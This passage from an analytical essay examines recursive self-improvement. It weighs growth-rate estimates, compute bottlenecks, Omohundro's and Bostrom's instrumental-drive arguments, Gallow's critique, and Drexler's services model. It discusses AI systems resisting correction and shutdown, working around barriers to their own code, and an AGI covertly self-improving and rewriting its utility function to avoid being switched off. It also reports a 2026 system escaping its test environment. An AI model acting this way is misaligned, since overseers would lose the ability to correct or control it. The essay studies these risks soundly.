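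Davidson and Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about the returns and conclude that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome the growing difficulty. But their estimates aren't independent of the earlier ones, since they draw heavily on a 2024 study led by Besiroglu, according to the follow-up paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that on the evidence from both Erdil's group and Davidson and Eth, progress would not accelerate without the feedback from automated research, and would slow down if the number of human researchers stayed fixed.

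The most recent figures are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three fields of AI research, with central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the ratio stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. But the 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the third rules out a slowdown.

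The calculation uses averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which are also a little suspicious because λ should be at most 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress more than two and a half times as fast. If λ is really 1 and the ratio between the two numbers is right, *r* falls from 1.39 to about 1.28, which still means acceleration, but at a slower rate.

Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be lower, because the data come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some of the progress that looks like better software may have needed bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves large systems but helps small ones relatively little. They say the figure could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements to the later stages of training and to scaffolds. I think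 an *r* above 1 is plausible for AI software, but the evidence doesn't rule out one below 1.

The equation also assumes that a copy of an AI researcher adds as much as another person would. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, defends the explosion hypothesis. When the co-author posted it online, a commenter challenged this assumption, arguing that copies of one system share the same training and blind spots, while science depends on people who disagree. The co-author replied that a company hiring thousands of extra engineers has to accept progressively weaker candidates, whereas every copy of an excellent researcher is excellent. Both effects seem real, and nobody in the exchange could say which was larger.

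### Testing the proportionality thesis

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above the human level. He thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

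Thorstad then examines Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers supported it by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less capable of designing a computer.

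Both objections succeed against the example. They leave the thesis with little support but don't show that it is false, and Chalmers needed it to hold for only about a hundred steps. Thorstad also argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds. The effect depends heavily on how small the decline is. With a constant gain of 10% per round, capability grows without limit. If each percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the last (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), capability never reaches three times its starting level. If each gain is only a hundredth smaller, the limit is about 17,000 times the starting level.

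Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, this is partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. The objection still has force against anyone who predicts explosive growth in *intelligence* without saying how to measure it. It is weaker against the efficiency version of the argument, which concerns how much research a given set of computers can do.

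### When labour is not enough

AI research needs both researchers to design experiments and computing power to run them. Economists call two inputs *complements* when more of one is of little use without more of the other, like bakers and ovens, and *substitutes* when one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

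Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in the standard formula, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with no more computing power. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the effort doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour could only double it. With σ at 0.5, a company could have millions of brilliant AI researchers who spent most of their time waiting for computing power.

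Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered staff numbers, wages, computing power and the cost of renting it. They looked at how much more computing power per employee a company uses when wages rise relative to the price of computing. A large response suggests that computing power can replace labour.

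One estimate of σ, based on raw computing power, is 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are strong substitutes. The other, based on how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

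The answers differ because, relative to wages, computation became much cheaper, while a experiment at the scale of the largest training runs became more expensive because those runs grew so fast. By the first measure, companies bought so much more computation as its price fell that wages took a smaller share of their spending, so they were treating computation as a substitute for researchers. By the second, companies spent a growing share on large experiments even as their price rose, which suggests that they couldn't replace those experiments with more researchers.

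If σ is above 1, acceleration depends on whether *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, software progress can accelerate without more computing power only if ideas get *easier* to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which specification is correct, and the data are too weak to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one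 to three.

The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, σ fell to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now describes the pair's findings as inconclusive.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson and Eth note that this has happened before, and expect that it could keep speeding up both experiments and training runs. Whitfill and Wu's second specification allows for this, but the gain cancels out. An algorithm that makes every computation twice as useful improves the experiments, but it also improves the full-sized model that they have to approximate. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size, they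 could run a thousand times as many. A single improvement like this would raise the limit without removing it, so the predictions would have to keep getting better. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

### The slowest part of the work

Some research tasks may also resist automation, however much computing power is available. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. If the tasks follow one another, the whole job speeds up by

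1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does 80% of research work 100 times as fast, a project that took 100 days would take 20.8 days, 20 of them for the work that AI didn't speed up. The project would be about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the automated work took no time, those 20 days would remain, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

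| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Thorstad uses the 90% case, in which the limit is tenfold, to argue that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. His arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that the share of work AI can't speed up stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks and lets the share that only people can do shrink as AI improves. If that share falls from 20% to 10% and then 5%, the limit rises from fivefold to tenfold and then twentyfold. Growth keeps accelerating only if AI continues to take over new kinds of task, rather than just doing the old ones faster. The model excludes shortages of computing power for training and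 experiments by design, so it addresses only this part of Thorstad's objection.

Training runs are also slow, and can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Changes that a system cannot check

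A system might have plenty of labour and computing power and still be unable to tell which changes would make it better. Yampolskiy considers a brute-force approach, in which a system searches all possible programs up to a certain length for one that it can prove is an improvement. The search would eventually find such a program if one exists, but it isn't practical, because there are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible programs just 1,000 bits long. The system could instead design and test its replacement as an engineer would. Testing is harder for a general system than for a specialised one, since a change that improves its mathematics may make its writing worse.

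Yampolskiy also conjectures that there may be an upper bound on the number of significant improvements any system can make. He calls it an open problem whether a system of any ability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) offers a more formal argument. It builds on von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally or more complex ones. The paper proposes a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can obtain an adequate description of itself, simulate its own operation and use the results to choose changes.

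Part of this is mathematics. Under stated assumptions, they prove that programs with complete power to modify themselves can exist, and that such programs need a two-part structure, in which one part runs and the other describes it. They also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly judge every possible change. For example, a change might make a program first carry out an unrelated calculation and then do its job twice as well. That change is an improvement only if the calculation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will.

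This proof rules out a method that correctly judges every change, but a system can still judge many particular changes. For example, a chess program can play 10,000 games against a modified version of itself and keep the version that wins more often. Human engineers face the same limit and have still improved AI for decades.

Zhang and colleagues make clear that they are hypothesising when they claim that a threshold of this kind applies to language models, and their view that current models fall below it is also a hypothesis. Their evidence includes the finding that models that criticise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds. It also includes *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety and accuracy. Both problems could have causes other than a lack of self-knowledge. AlphaZero learned from its own games without collapsing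 because the rules of chess determined which side had won, so a reliable outside check may matter more than introspection.

The threshold also matters less for recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. The people who built today's models had no complete description of their own brains and couldn't interpret the models' weights. They improved the training process and tested the resulting models. An AI system could design its successor the same way, without understanding itself.

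### Room for a temporary speed-up

All these limits are compatible with a period of much faster progress. If AI speeds up 80% of research, the fivefold limit still allows five years of progress at the old pace in one year. Thorstad's argument is about growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and he says diminishing returns may not be a great threat to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

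Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they say could produce "growth spurts". Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Progress speeds up at first. But even if AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and the spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. A spurt can also end because a process is close to its maximum efficiency. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

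The size of a possible spurt is mostly guesswork. A post about *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the follow-up to Davidson and Eth's work, gives a roughly 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Even Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

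## The case that any goal-directed system would want to improve itself

The growth equations describe what happens if someone keeps working on the next improvement, but not who would do that work or why. An AI company can order its systems to do the research. Some theorists think it wouldn't have to, because a system with almost any goal would find self-improvement useful and pursue it unprompted.

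### From a goal to a drive

Omohundro gave this argument its best-known form in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on that paper, used a chess-playing robot as his main example. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It made no difference to him what the goal was or how people had built the system. His argument has four steps:

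1. The system has a goal, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can change its own software or hardware, and it can foresee at least some of the effects.
3. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, and an improvement lasts, so it pays off in everything the system does afterwards.
4. The system will therefore try to improve itself, unless something counteracts the tendency.

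The argument does not assume that the system wants to be intelligent. If a chess robot finds a faster way to search through possible moves, using it will win the robot more games for as long as it runs, and that is reason enough to make the change.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses a hypothetical case to show how such a drive could surprise people. Programmers build an experimental AGI of below-human intelligence, give it some simple tools and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. The system cares about nothing else, but it sees that a more intelligent version of itself would eventually make more paperclips, so it starts improving itself without being told to. By the time the programmers find out, it has reached roughly human-level intelligence.

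Omohundro doubted that people could stop a powerful system from improving itself. He argued that if they denied it access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and that if they made it averse to changing itself, it might build other agents to run the improved code. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature", and pointed out that people spend $8 billion a year on improving themselves. But his premises support only a tendency to self-improve, and they don't show that it would be strong enough to make a system work around every obstacle.

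Omohundro also counted becoming more rational as an improvement. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles endlessly without ending up better off by their own standards, and other people could make money from them. Omohundro expected that a system that inspects its own design would remove all such weaknesses, unless doing so took too many resources.

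Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in a more general form. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting grains of sand. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, including survival, resources and "cognitive enhancement", because these would help with a wide range of final goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filling in a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

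Bostrom expected agents to seek self-improvement under narrower conditions than Omohundro did. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes time, effort or storage, an agent may prefer to have less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, since keeping a few does little harm if nobody offers it bets that exploit them. He expected a rational agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in one "special case", where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future as it likes.

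### When improving pays

These conditions fit into a short calculation. Suppose a system has a goal worth *V* to it and a chance *p* of achieving that goal as it is. An improvement would raise the chance to *p′* but would cost *c*. There is also a chance *q* that the successor abandons the goal, in which case it achieves nothing that the original system values. Improving pays only if

(1 − q)p′V − c > pV

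The left side is what the system can expect if it improves, and the right side is what it can expect if it stays as it is. If the improvement is free, the condition becomes

q < 1 − p/p′

A system that could raise its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.90 should therefore accept up to about an 89% risk of losing its goal. If the improvement would only raise that chance from 0.99 to 0.999, the system should refuse unless the risk is below about 0.9%. The table also lists the limits when the improvement uses up 5% of the goal's value.

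| Chance of success now | Chance after improving | Highest acceptable q, no cost | Highest acceptable q, cost of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9% | never pays |

Since *p′* can't exceed 1, *q* must be smaller than the system's current chance of failure. A system that is already 99% likely to succeed should turn down a 2% risk of losing its goal, no matter how much more capable its successor would be.

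The table assumes a goal that the system either achieves or doesn't. If the system instead wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally, it has to compare expected numbers of paperclips. A successor that would make twice as many is then worth having whenever *q* is below 50%. That threshold is the same whether the system can now make a thousand paperclips or a trillion, whereas with a goal the system can finish, the case for improvement gets weaker as success becomes more likely.

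Limiting the goal doesn't necessarily remove the drive. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it made them correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check them again and again if it had nothing better to do. He was writing about resources, but the calculation gives the same result for intelligence. When *c* and *q* are both zero, even the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth taking, though a small cost is enough to change that.

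Self-improvement also has to be better than every other option, not only better than staying the same. Suppose the system in the first row could ask an outside expert for help, which would raise its chance of success to 0.85 with no risk to its goal. Improving itself would still raise that chance to 0.90, but the highest acceptable *q* would fall from 89% to about 5.6%.

Omohundro's conclusion therefore follows for a system that is far from achieving its goal, can improve itself using few resources, predicts that its successor will keep the goal, and has no easier way to get the same help. A system might meet all four conditions, but having a goal doesn't guarantee any of them.

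### Why it would keep its goal

The risk *q* counts against improvement because the system judges its successor by the goal it has now. Miller and colleagues explain this with a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it would probably reject thumbtacks.

Omohundro drew the same conclusion and thought it would make systems cautious. Even a slight change to a system's goal could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected systems to study themselves in detail and work out exactly what their goals were before changing anything. Bostrom thought that keeping the goal was in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as one of them pursues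 the goal.

Miller and colleagues argue that a rational AGI should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve its current goal better. In the paperclip story, the programmers become alarmed and might switch the AGI off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but they would have no reason to believe that it would keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. So it rewrites its *utility function*, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. In most cases where an AGI should change its goal, other agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function, and their response must matter to the AGI.

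Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the reasoning mathematically. At every step, the agent in their model chooses an action and also chooses either the utility function or the *policy*, meaning the rule for selecting actions, that it will use at the next step. It can make any such change whenever it likes. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ (gamma) makes later steps count for less. They compared three kinds of agent:

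- **Hedonistic agents** judge each future moment by the utility function they will have at that moment. Their best option is to install a function that gives every situation a value of 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible score (10 if γ is 0.9). A chess agent of this kind that found a way to edit its utility function could stop caring about chess altogether. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.
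- **Ignorant agents** use their current utility function but predict the future as if their current policy will stay in place. They see no difference between changing themselves and not changing, so they may damage themselves by accident.
- **Realistic agents** also use their current utility function, but they predict what their modified selves would actually do. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, because a future self that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

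Only realistic agents modify themselves safely. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. A replacement that would act worse in some situation the agent might meet has a lower expected value than its current policy, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later choice.

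"Safely" here means safely for the agent's original goal, which may not be what people want. A realistic agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' later attempts to correct it. An agent built to learn its values gradually would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

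These results support the claim about keeping goals much more than the claim about seeking improvement. The realistic agent in the theorem already has the best possible policy, so it gains nothing by changing it. Only an imperfect system could want to become more capable, and such a system may misjudge its successor. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, whereas a real system would have to estimate *q*. The ignorant agent shows why Omohundro needed his second premise. It has a goal but can't foresee the effects of changing itself, so it has no drive to improve and no reason to be careful.

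Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On their view, an agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. An agent that drops its goal doesn't fail in this way, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't seem to affect a system that actually maximises expected paperclips. That system has to decide whether to switch to thumbtacks while it still wants paperclips, and it can see that switching would produce fewer of them. If other kinds of system care less about keeping their goals, they also have less reason to turn down an improvement that might change those goals.

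### Useful but not worth pursuing

Several philosophers think Bostrom moved too quickly from what would be useful to what agents would do. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would raise the chance of achieving many different goals, and that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to enhance its mind first, since that would delay the milk.

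One possible reply is that a superintelligence would find these things much less burdensome to get. Gallow objects that a burden is whatever an agent doesn't want to bear, so this reply already assumes something about the system's desires. Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis implies that people can't infer those desires from its intelligence. The objection applies to burdens such as delay, which one agent might mind and another might not. It has less force for computing time, which any program has to use.

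Gallow then investigated what an agent would do if its desires were random. He imagined giving each way the world could turn out a random value, with no bias towards any of them. He proved that, for any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If its only options are to improve itself or not, it is equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more options, an agent with random desires can be more likely to choose some than others. An option with one certain outcome has the value of that outcome, which might be very high or very low. An option with many possible outcomes has the average of their values, which is seldom extreme, so it is less likely to be the best. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is slightly more likely to make choices that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, the probabilities of the three options are about 38%,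 33% and 29%. He thinks self-improvement probably leaves *more* to chance, because an agent can't know what it will decide once its mind is different. He does find a bias towards keeping the same desires, so on his account Bostrom is right about preserving goals but not about self-improvement.

Critics object that analysing a single decision leaves out the main benefit of self-improvement, which is putting a system in a better position for later decisions. Gallow also studied sequences of decisions and found a bias towards early choices that open up more options. Suppose improving makes nine further plans possible and not improving allows only one. If each of the ten plans is equally likely to be the best, the agent has a 90% chance of wanting to improve. But plans that depend on an altered mind are less predictable, which counts against them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion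 of an earlier draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

Gallow's assumption about random desires is the easiest part of his argument to question. He lets the agent care about every detail of how the world turns out, including whether it improved itself, so it may simply dislike self-improvement. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, formally defended Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims. According to Gallow, they used a coarser description of the world, in which different actions can lead to the same outcome. That seems closer to a system that wants paperclips and doesn't mind how it gets them, but it also assumes the kind of goal that self-improvement is most likely to help with. Gallow asked his critics which distribution of desires he should use instead. The obvious candidate is the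 range of goals that training produces, but nobody can work that out from decision theory alone.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the action raises the chance of success, but this requires a baseline to compare against. Sharadin imagines an academic who has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes now and then, and almost none if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance is already about 91%. Compared with that 91%, publishing now and then lowers his chance, although it is much better than not publishing. Sharadin suggests that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, and argues that this undermines Bostrom's claim that almost any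 goal gives a superintelligence reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

A defender of the drive to self-improve can accept that whether an action promotes a goal depends on what it is compared with. Expected utility already compares options, as in the example of the system that could improve itself or ask an expert. But the defender can't conclude that a system will improve itself without considering its other options, because improving may be better than doing nothing but worse than getting on with the task.

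Defenders also reply, more simply, that instrumental convergence was only ever meant as a rough prediction. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes. The comparison is fair for long journeys, but a driver with a full tank and two miles to go has no reason to stop for fuel, and many of the tasks people give AI systems are short.

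Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that even an AI that wants power may not want it strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals. A drive to improve could also be weak. The system would then accept a reliable improvement that took no effort or resources, but would not break through the barriers Omohundro described.

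## The case that the directive has to come from people

Some of Omohundro's critics deny that general intelligence supplies any drive to improve, even a weak one. They see intelligence as a potential that limits what a system could do but doesn't determine how much of that it will try to do. An AGI might therefore be able to improve itself but have no incentive to until someone gave it one.

Evolution normally gives human infants drives, such as the urges to eat, avoid pain, win status and find a mate. A child without any of them might still have the brain of a future scientist or president, but would have no reason to become either. People have ambitions partly because their ancestors competed to survive and have children, and a computer program has no such ancestors.

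The critics doubt that any level of intelligence would make a chess program like Omohundro's robot start improving itself without limit. People who worry about AI usually argue that a system won't be friendly, in the sense of caring about human welfare, unless its designers find a way to make it so. Unlimited self-improvement is a complicated behaviour too, since the system has to understand its own design, judge possible changes and keep going through problems that nobody foresaw. The critics see no reason to expect self-improvement to appear by itself if friendliness won't.

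The comparison misses part of Omohundro's argument. He expected a system to work out that self-improvement was useful, just as a chess program works out that it should sacrifice its queen without being given that goal. Caring about people isn't useful for most goals in the same way. But an ordinary chess program finds the sacrifice by searching through possible moves, and changing its own code isn't one of them. Omohundro's argument therefore works only for a system that already considers changing itself as an option.

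### What an instruction leaves out

The critics say that an agent told to get to Africa, but not how or by when, could wait for continental drift to carry it there. This sounds stupid because people assume a traveller wants to arrive soon. An agent with no preference for speed or economy makes no mistake by waiting, and it has little reason to make itself more intelligent.

One answer is that speed and efficiency are among the first things people ask for when they build machines, and anyone who built an AGI to solve problems would want it to care how long the solutions took. The AGI would then have a reason to want anything that made it faster, including a better design. This is a good answer to the Africa example, but it also supports part of the critics' case, because the interest in self-improvement would follow from a preference for speed that people supplied.

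Another answer is that even a patient agent runs some risk of breaking down before it arrives. If being in Africa is worth 100 points to the agent, and it has a 0.00001% chance of breaking down each year, waiting a year lowers its expected score by 0.00001 points. Other things being equal, it should leave now. But they seldom are, and if hurrying lowered the score by even 0.0001 points, the agent should wait. An incentive this small could break a tie between two plans, but it wouldn't make a system redesign itself.

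Open-ended goals are a more serious problem for the critics. An agent that wants to be as certain as possible of reaching Africa, however long it takes, might begin by protecting itself and the continent from meteorites, even though nobody asked it to. Like Bostrom's agent checking its 32 paperclips, it could always become more certain, and more intelligence would help.

The critics reply that real machines seldom have goals like these, because engineers build them to work in a certain place, for a certain time and with certain resources. On this view, a system that pursued one goal across the whole world without any limits would require sophisticated design, and its makers would be unlikely to build it by accident. This is a reasonable description of most engineering, but it is reassuring only if the limits are part of the system's goal, because limits that the designers merely had in mind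 would not constrain what it does.

A related argument is that people must give a computer a method as well as a goal. A computer told to find the largest value of a formula can't do so until someone supplies a method, such as trying a thousand random numbers and keeping the best. If this is right, a system can't use self-improvement as a method unless people thought of it first.

Today's models have made this argument largely outdated. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system trained a small model without instructions on how to do it or further help. When he asked it to improve that model, it tried and evaluated many kinds of change, apparently with some success. The result was still far less capable than the system that built it, though Conitzer notes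 that an ordinary user presumably gets little computing power. The system chose the methods by itself, but the aim came entirely from Conitzer.

The critics' position also concerns what a typical AGI would do, and the typical case may not matter much. If each of 1,000 systems had an independent 0.1% chance of starting to improve itself without limit, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. That figure could be much lower if the systems aren't independent, as they might not be if many are copies of one model. But a single developer could build a system for this purpose, and the system wouldn't need any drive of its own.

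### Improvement without a self

The engineer Eric Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and argued that recursive improvement doesn't need a system that improves itself. He assumed that AI will gradually become able to automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concluded that AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research, including the work of automating more of it.

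In Drexler's account, many separate systems do this work. One might search for better network designs, another might tune a training run's settings, and others might test the results or look for faults. He pointed out that AI researchers in 2017 were already using automated searches to find better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to decide what to search through. Each system does a limited task and then stops. Their combined output is better AI technology, which developers use to build better versions of the same systems.

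Each improvement helps produce the next, but no part of the loop has to change itself or want the next improvement. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler contrasted this with the classic picture of an agent striving to become more intelligent. In his version, a shared base of technology improves "at AI speed".

He called the result *comprehensive AI services*. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, designing an aircraft part or developing new services. Together, the services could do anything that a superintelligent agent could do for people. His main example of a system with broad knowledge and narrow aims was a translator. A superb one would need to know psychology, history and chemistry, but if developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only to translate. In his view, strong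 optimisation for a limited task, such as research, makes a system less likely to do anything else, because time spent on other things is wasted.

Drexler thought that this arrangement would come before any self-improving agent, because it is easier to build. Packaging all the work of AI research as one agent doesn't make the work simpler, and it would prevent developers from testing the parts separately. A company that makes self-driving cars, for example, can combine the whole fleet's experience, train a new version centrally and test it before release, which is better than letting each car rewrite itself. And a technology powerful enough to produce a self-improving agent would first be useful for speeding up ordinary research.

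Language models have turned out less specialised than this. A single model can translate, write code, design experiments and judge the results, so copies of one general system, given different instructions, often carry out the different parts of the research process. Drexler's point about motive still holds, since an instruction can give a general model a limited task, but his point about structure is weaker, because services and agents are less separate when the same model can act as either. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected someone to build the agents unless others actively prevented it.

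### Why a missing drive is not much comfort

If improvement can recur without a drive, an intelligence explosion doesn't require a system that wants to improve itself. The growth equations contain terms for research labour, computing power and the difficulty of finding ideas, but none for who wants the research done. A company that tells a million copies of a model to work on its successor gets the same *r*, and the same growth curve, as a single machine that does so for its own reasons. Drexler thought his field's assumption that an explosion must wait for self-improving agents had encouraged complacency.

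Instrumental reasoning may also apply to the people giving the instructions. Better AI would help a company achieve almost any commercial aim, just as a better mind would help Omohundro's robot play chess. Drexler wrote that organisations and whole societies might be drawn towards the goals that Bostrom expected of intelligent agents, even if the AI systems they used were not. If so, an AI's lack of a drive to improve itself would matter little as long as the company running it wanted the improvement.

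A directive does have the advantage that people can withdraw it. Good made docility his condition for a safe ultraintelligent machine, and Drexler thought docility came naturally to systems that provide services. But withdrawing a directive achieves little if a competitor continues with its own. Conitzer reports that some participants at an AI safety event in October 2026 described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company or country does better by starting it whatever the others do. Others thought this description was inaccurate.

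Conitzer's working group at the event tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because the participants were imagining very different outcomes.

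People might also keep the formal power to stop but lose the understanding needed to use it well. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges may already defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar kind of case. Someone asked to approve a new AI design would find it even harder to refuse if the AI recommending it understood it far better than they did.

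Drexler was less worried about approval at this stage. He argued that basic AI research needs little human supervision because its algorithms and training methods don't affect the outside world until someone uses them in an application. Events in 2026 count against relying on that separation between research and application. A press release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes an AI system that had not yet been used in an application when it broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's working computers.

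### Who is giving the directive

Several startups now exist mainly to pursue recursive self-improvement. Conitzer names Recursive, which describes its work as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence", and lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as others in the field.

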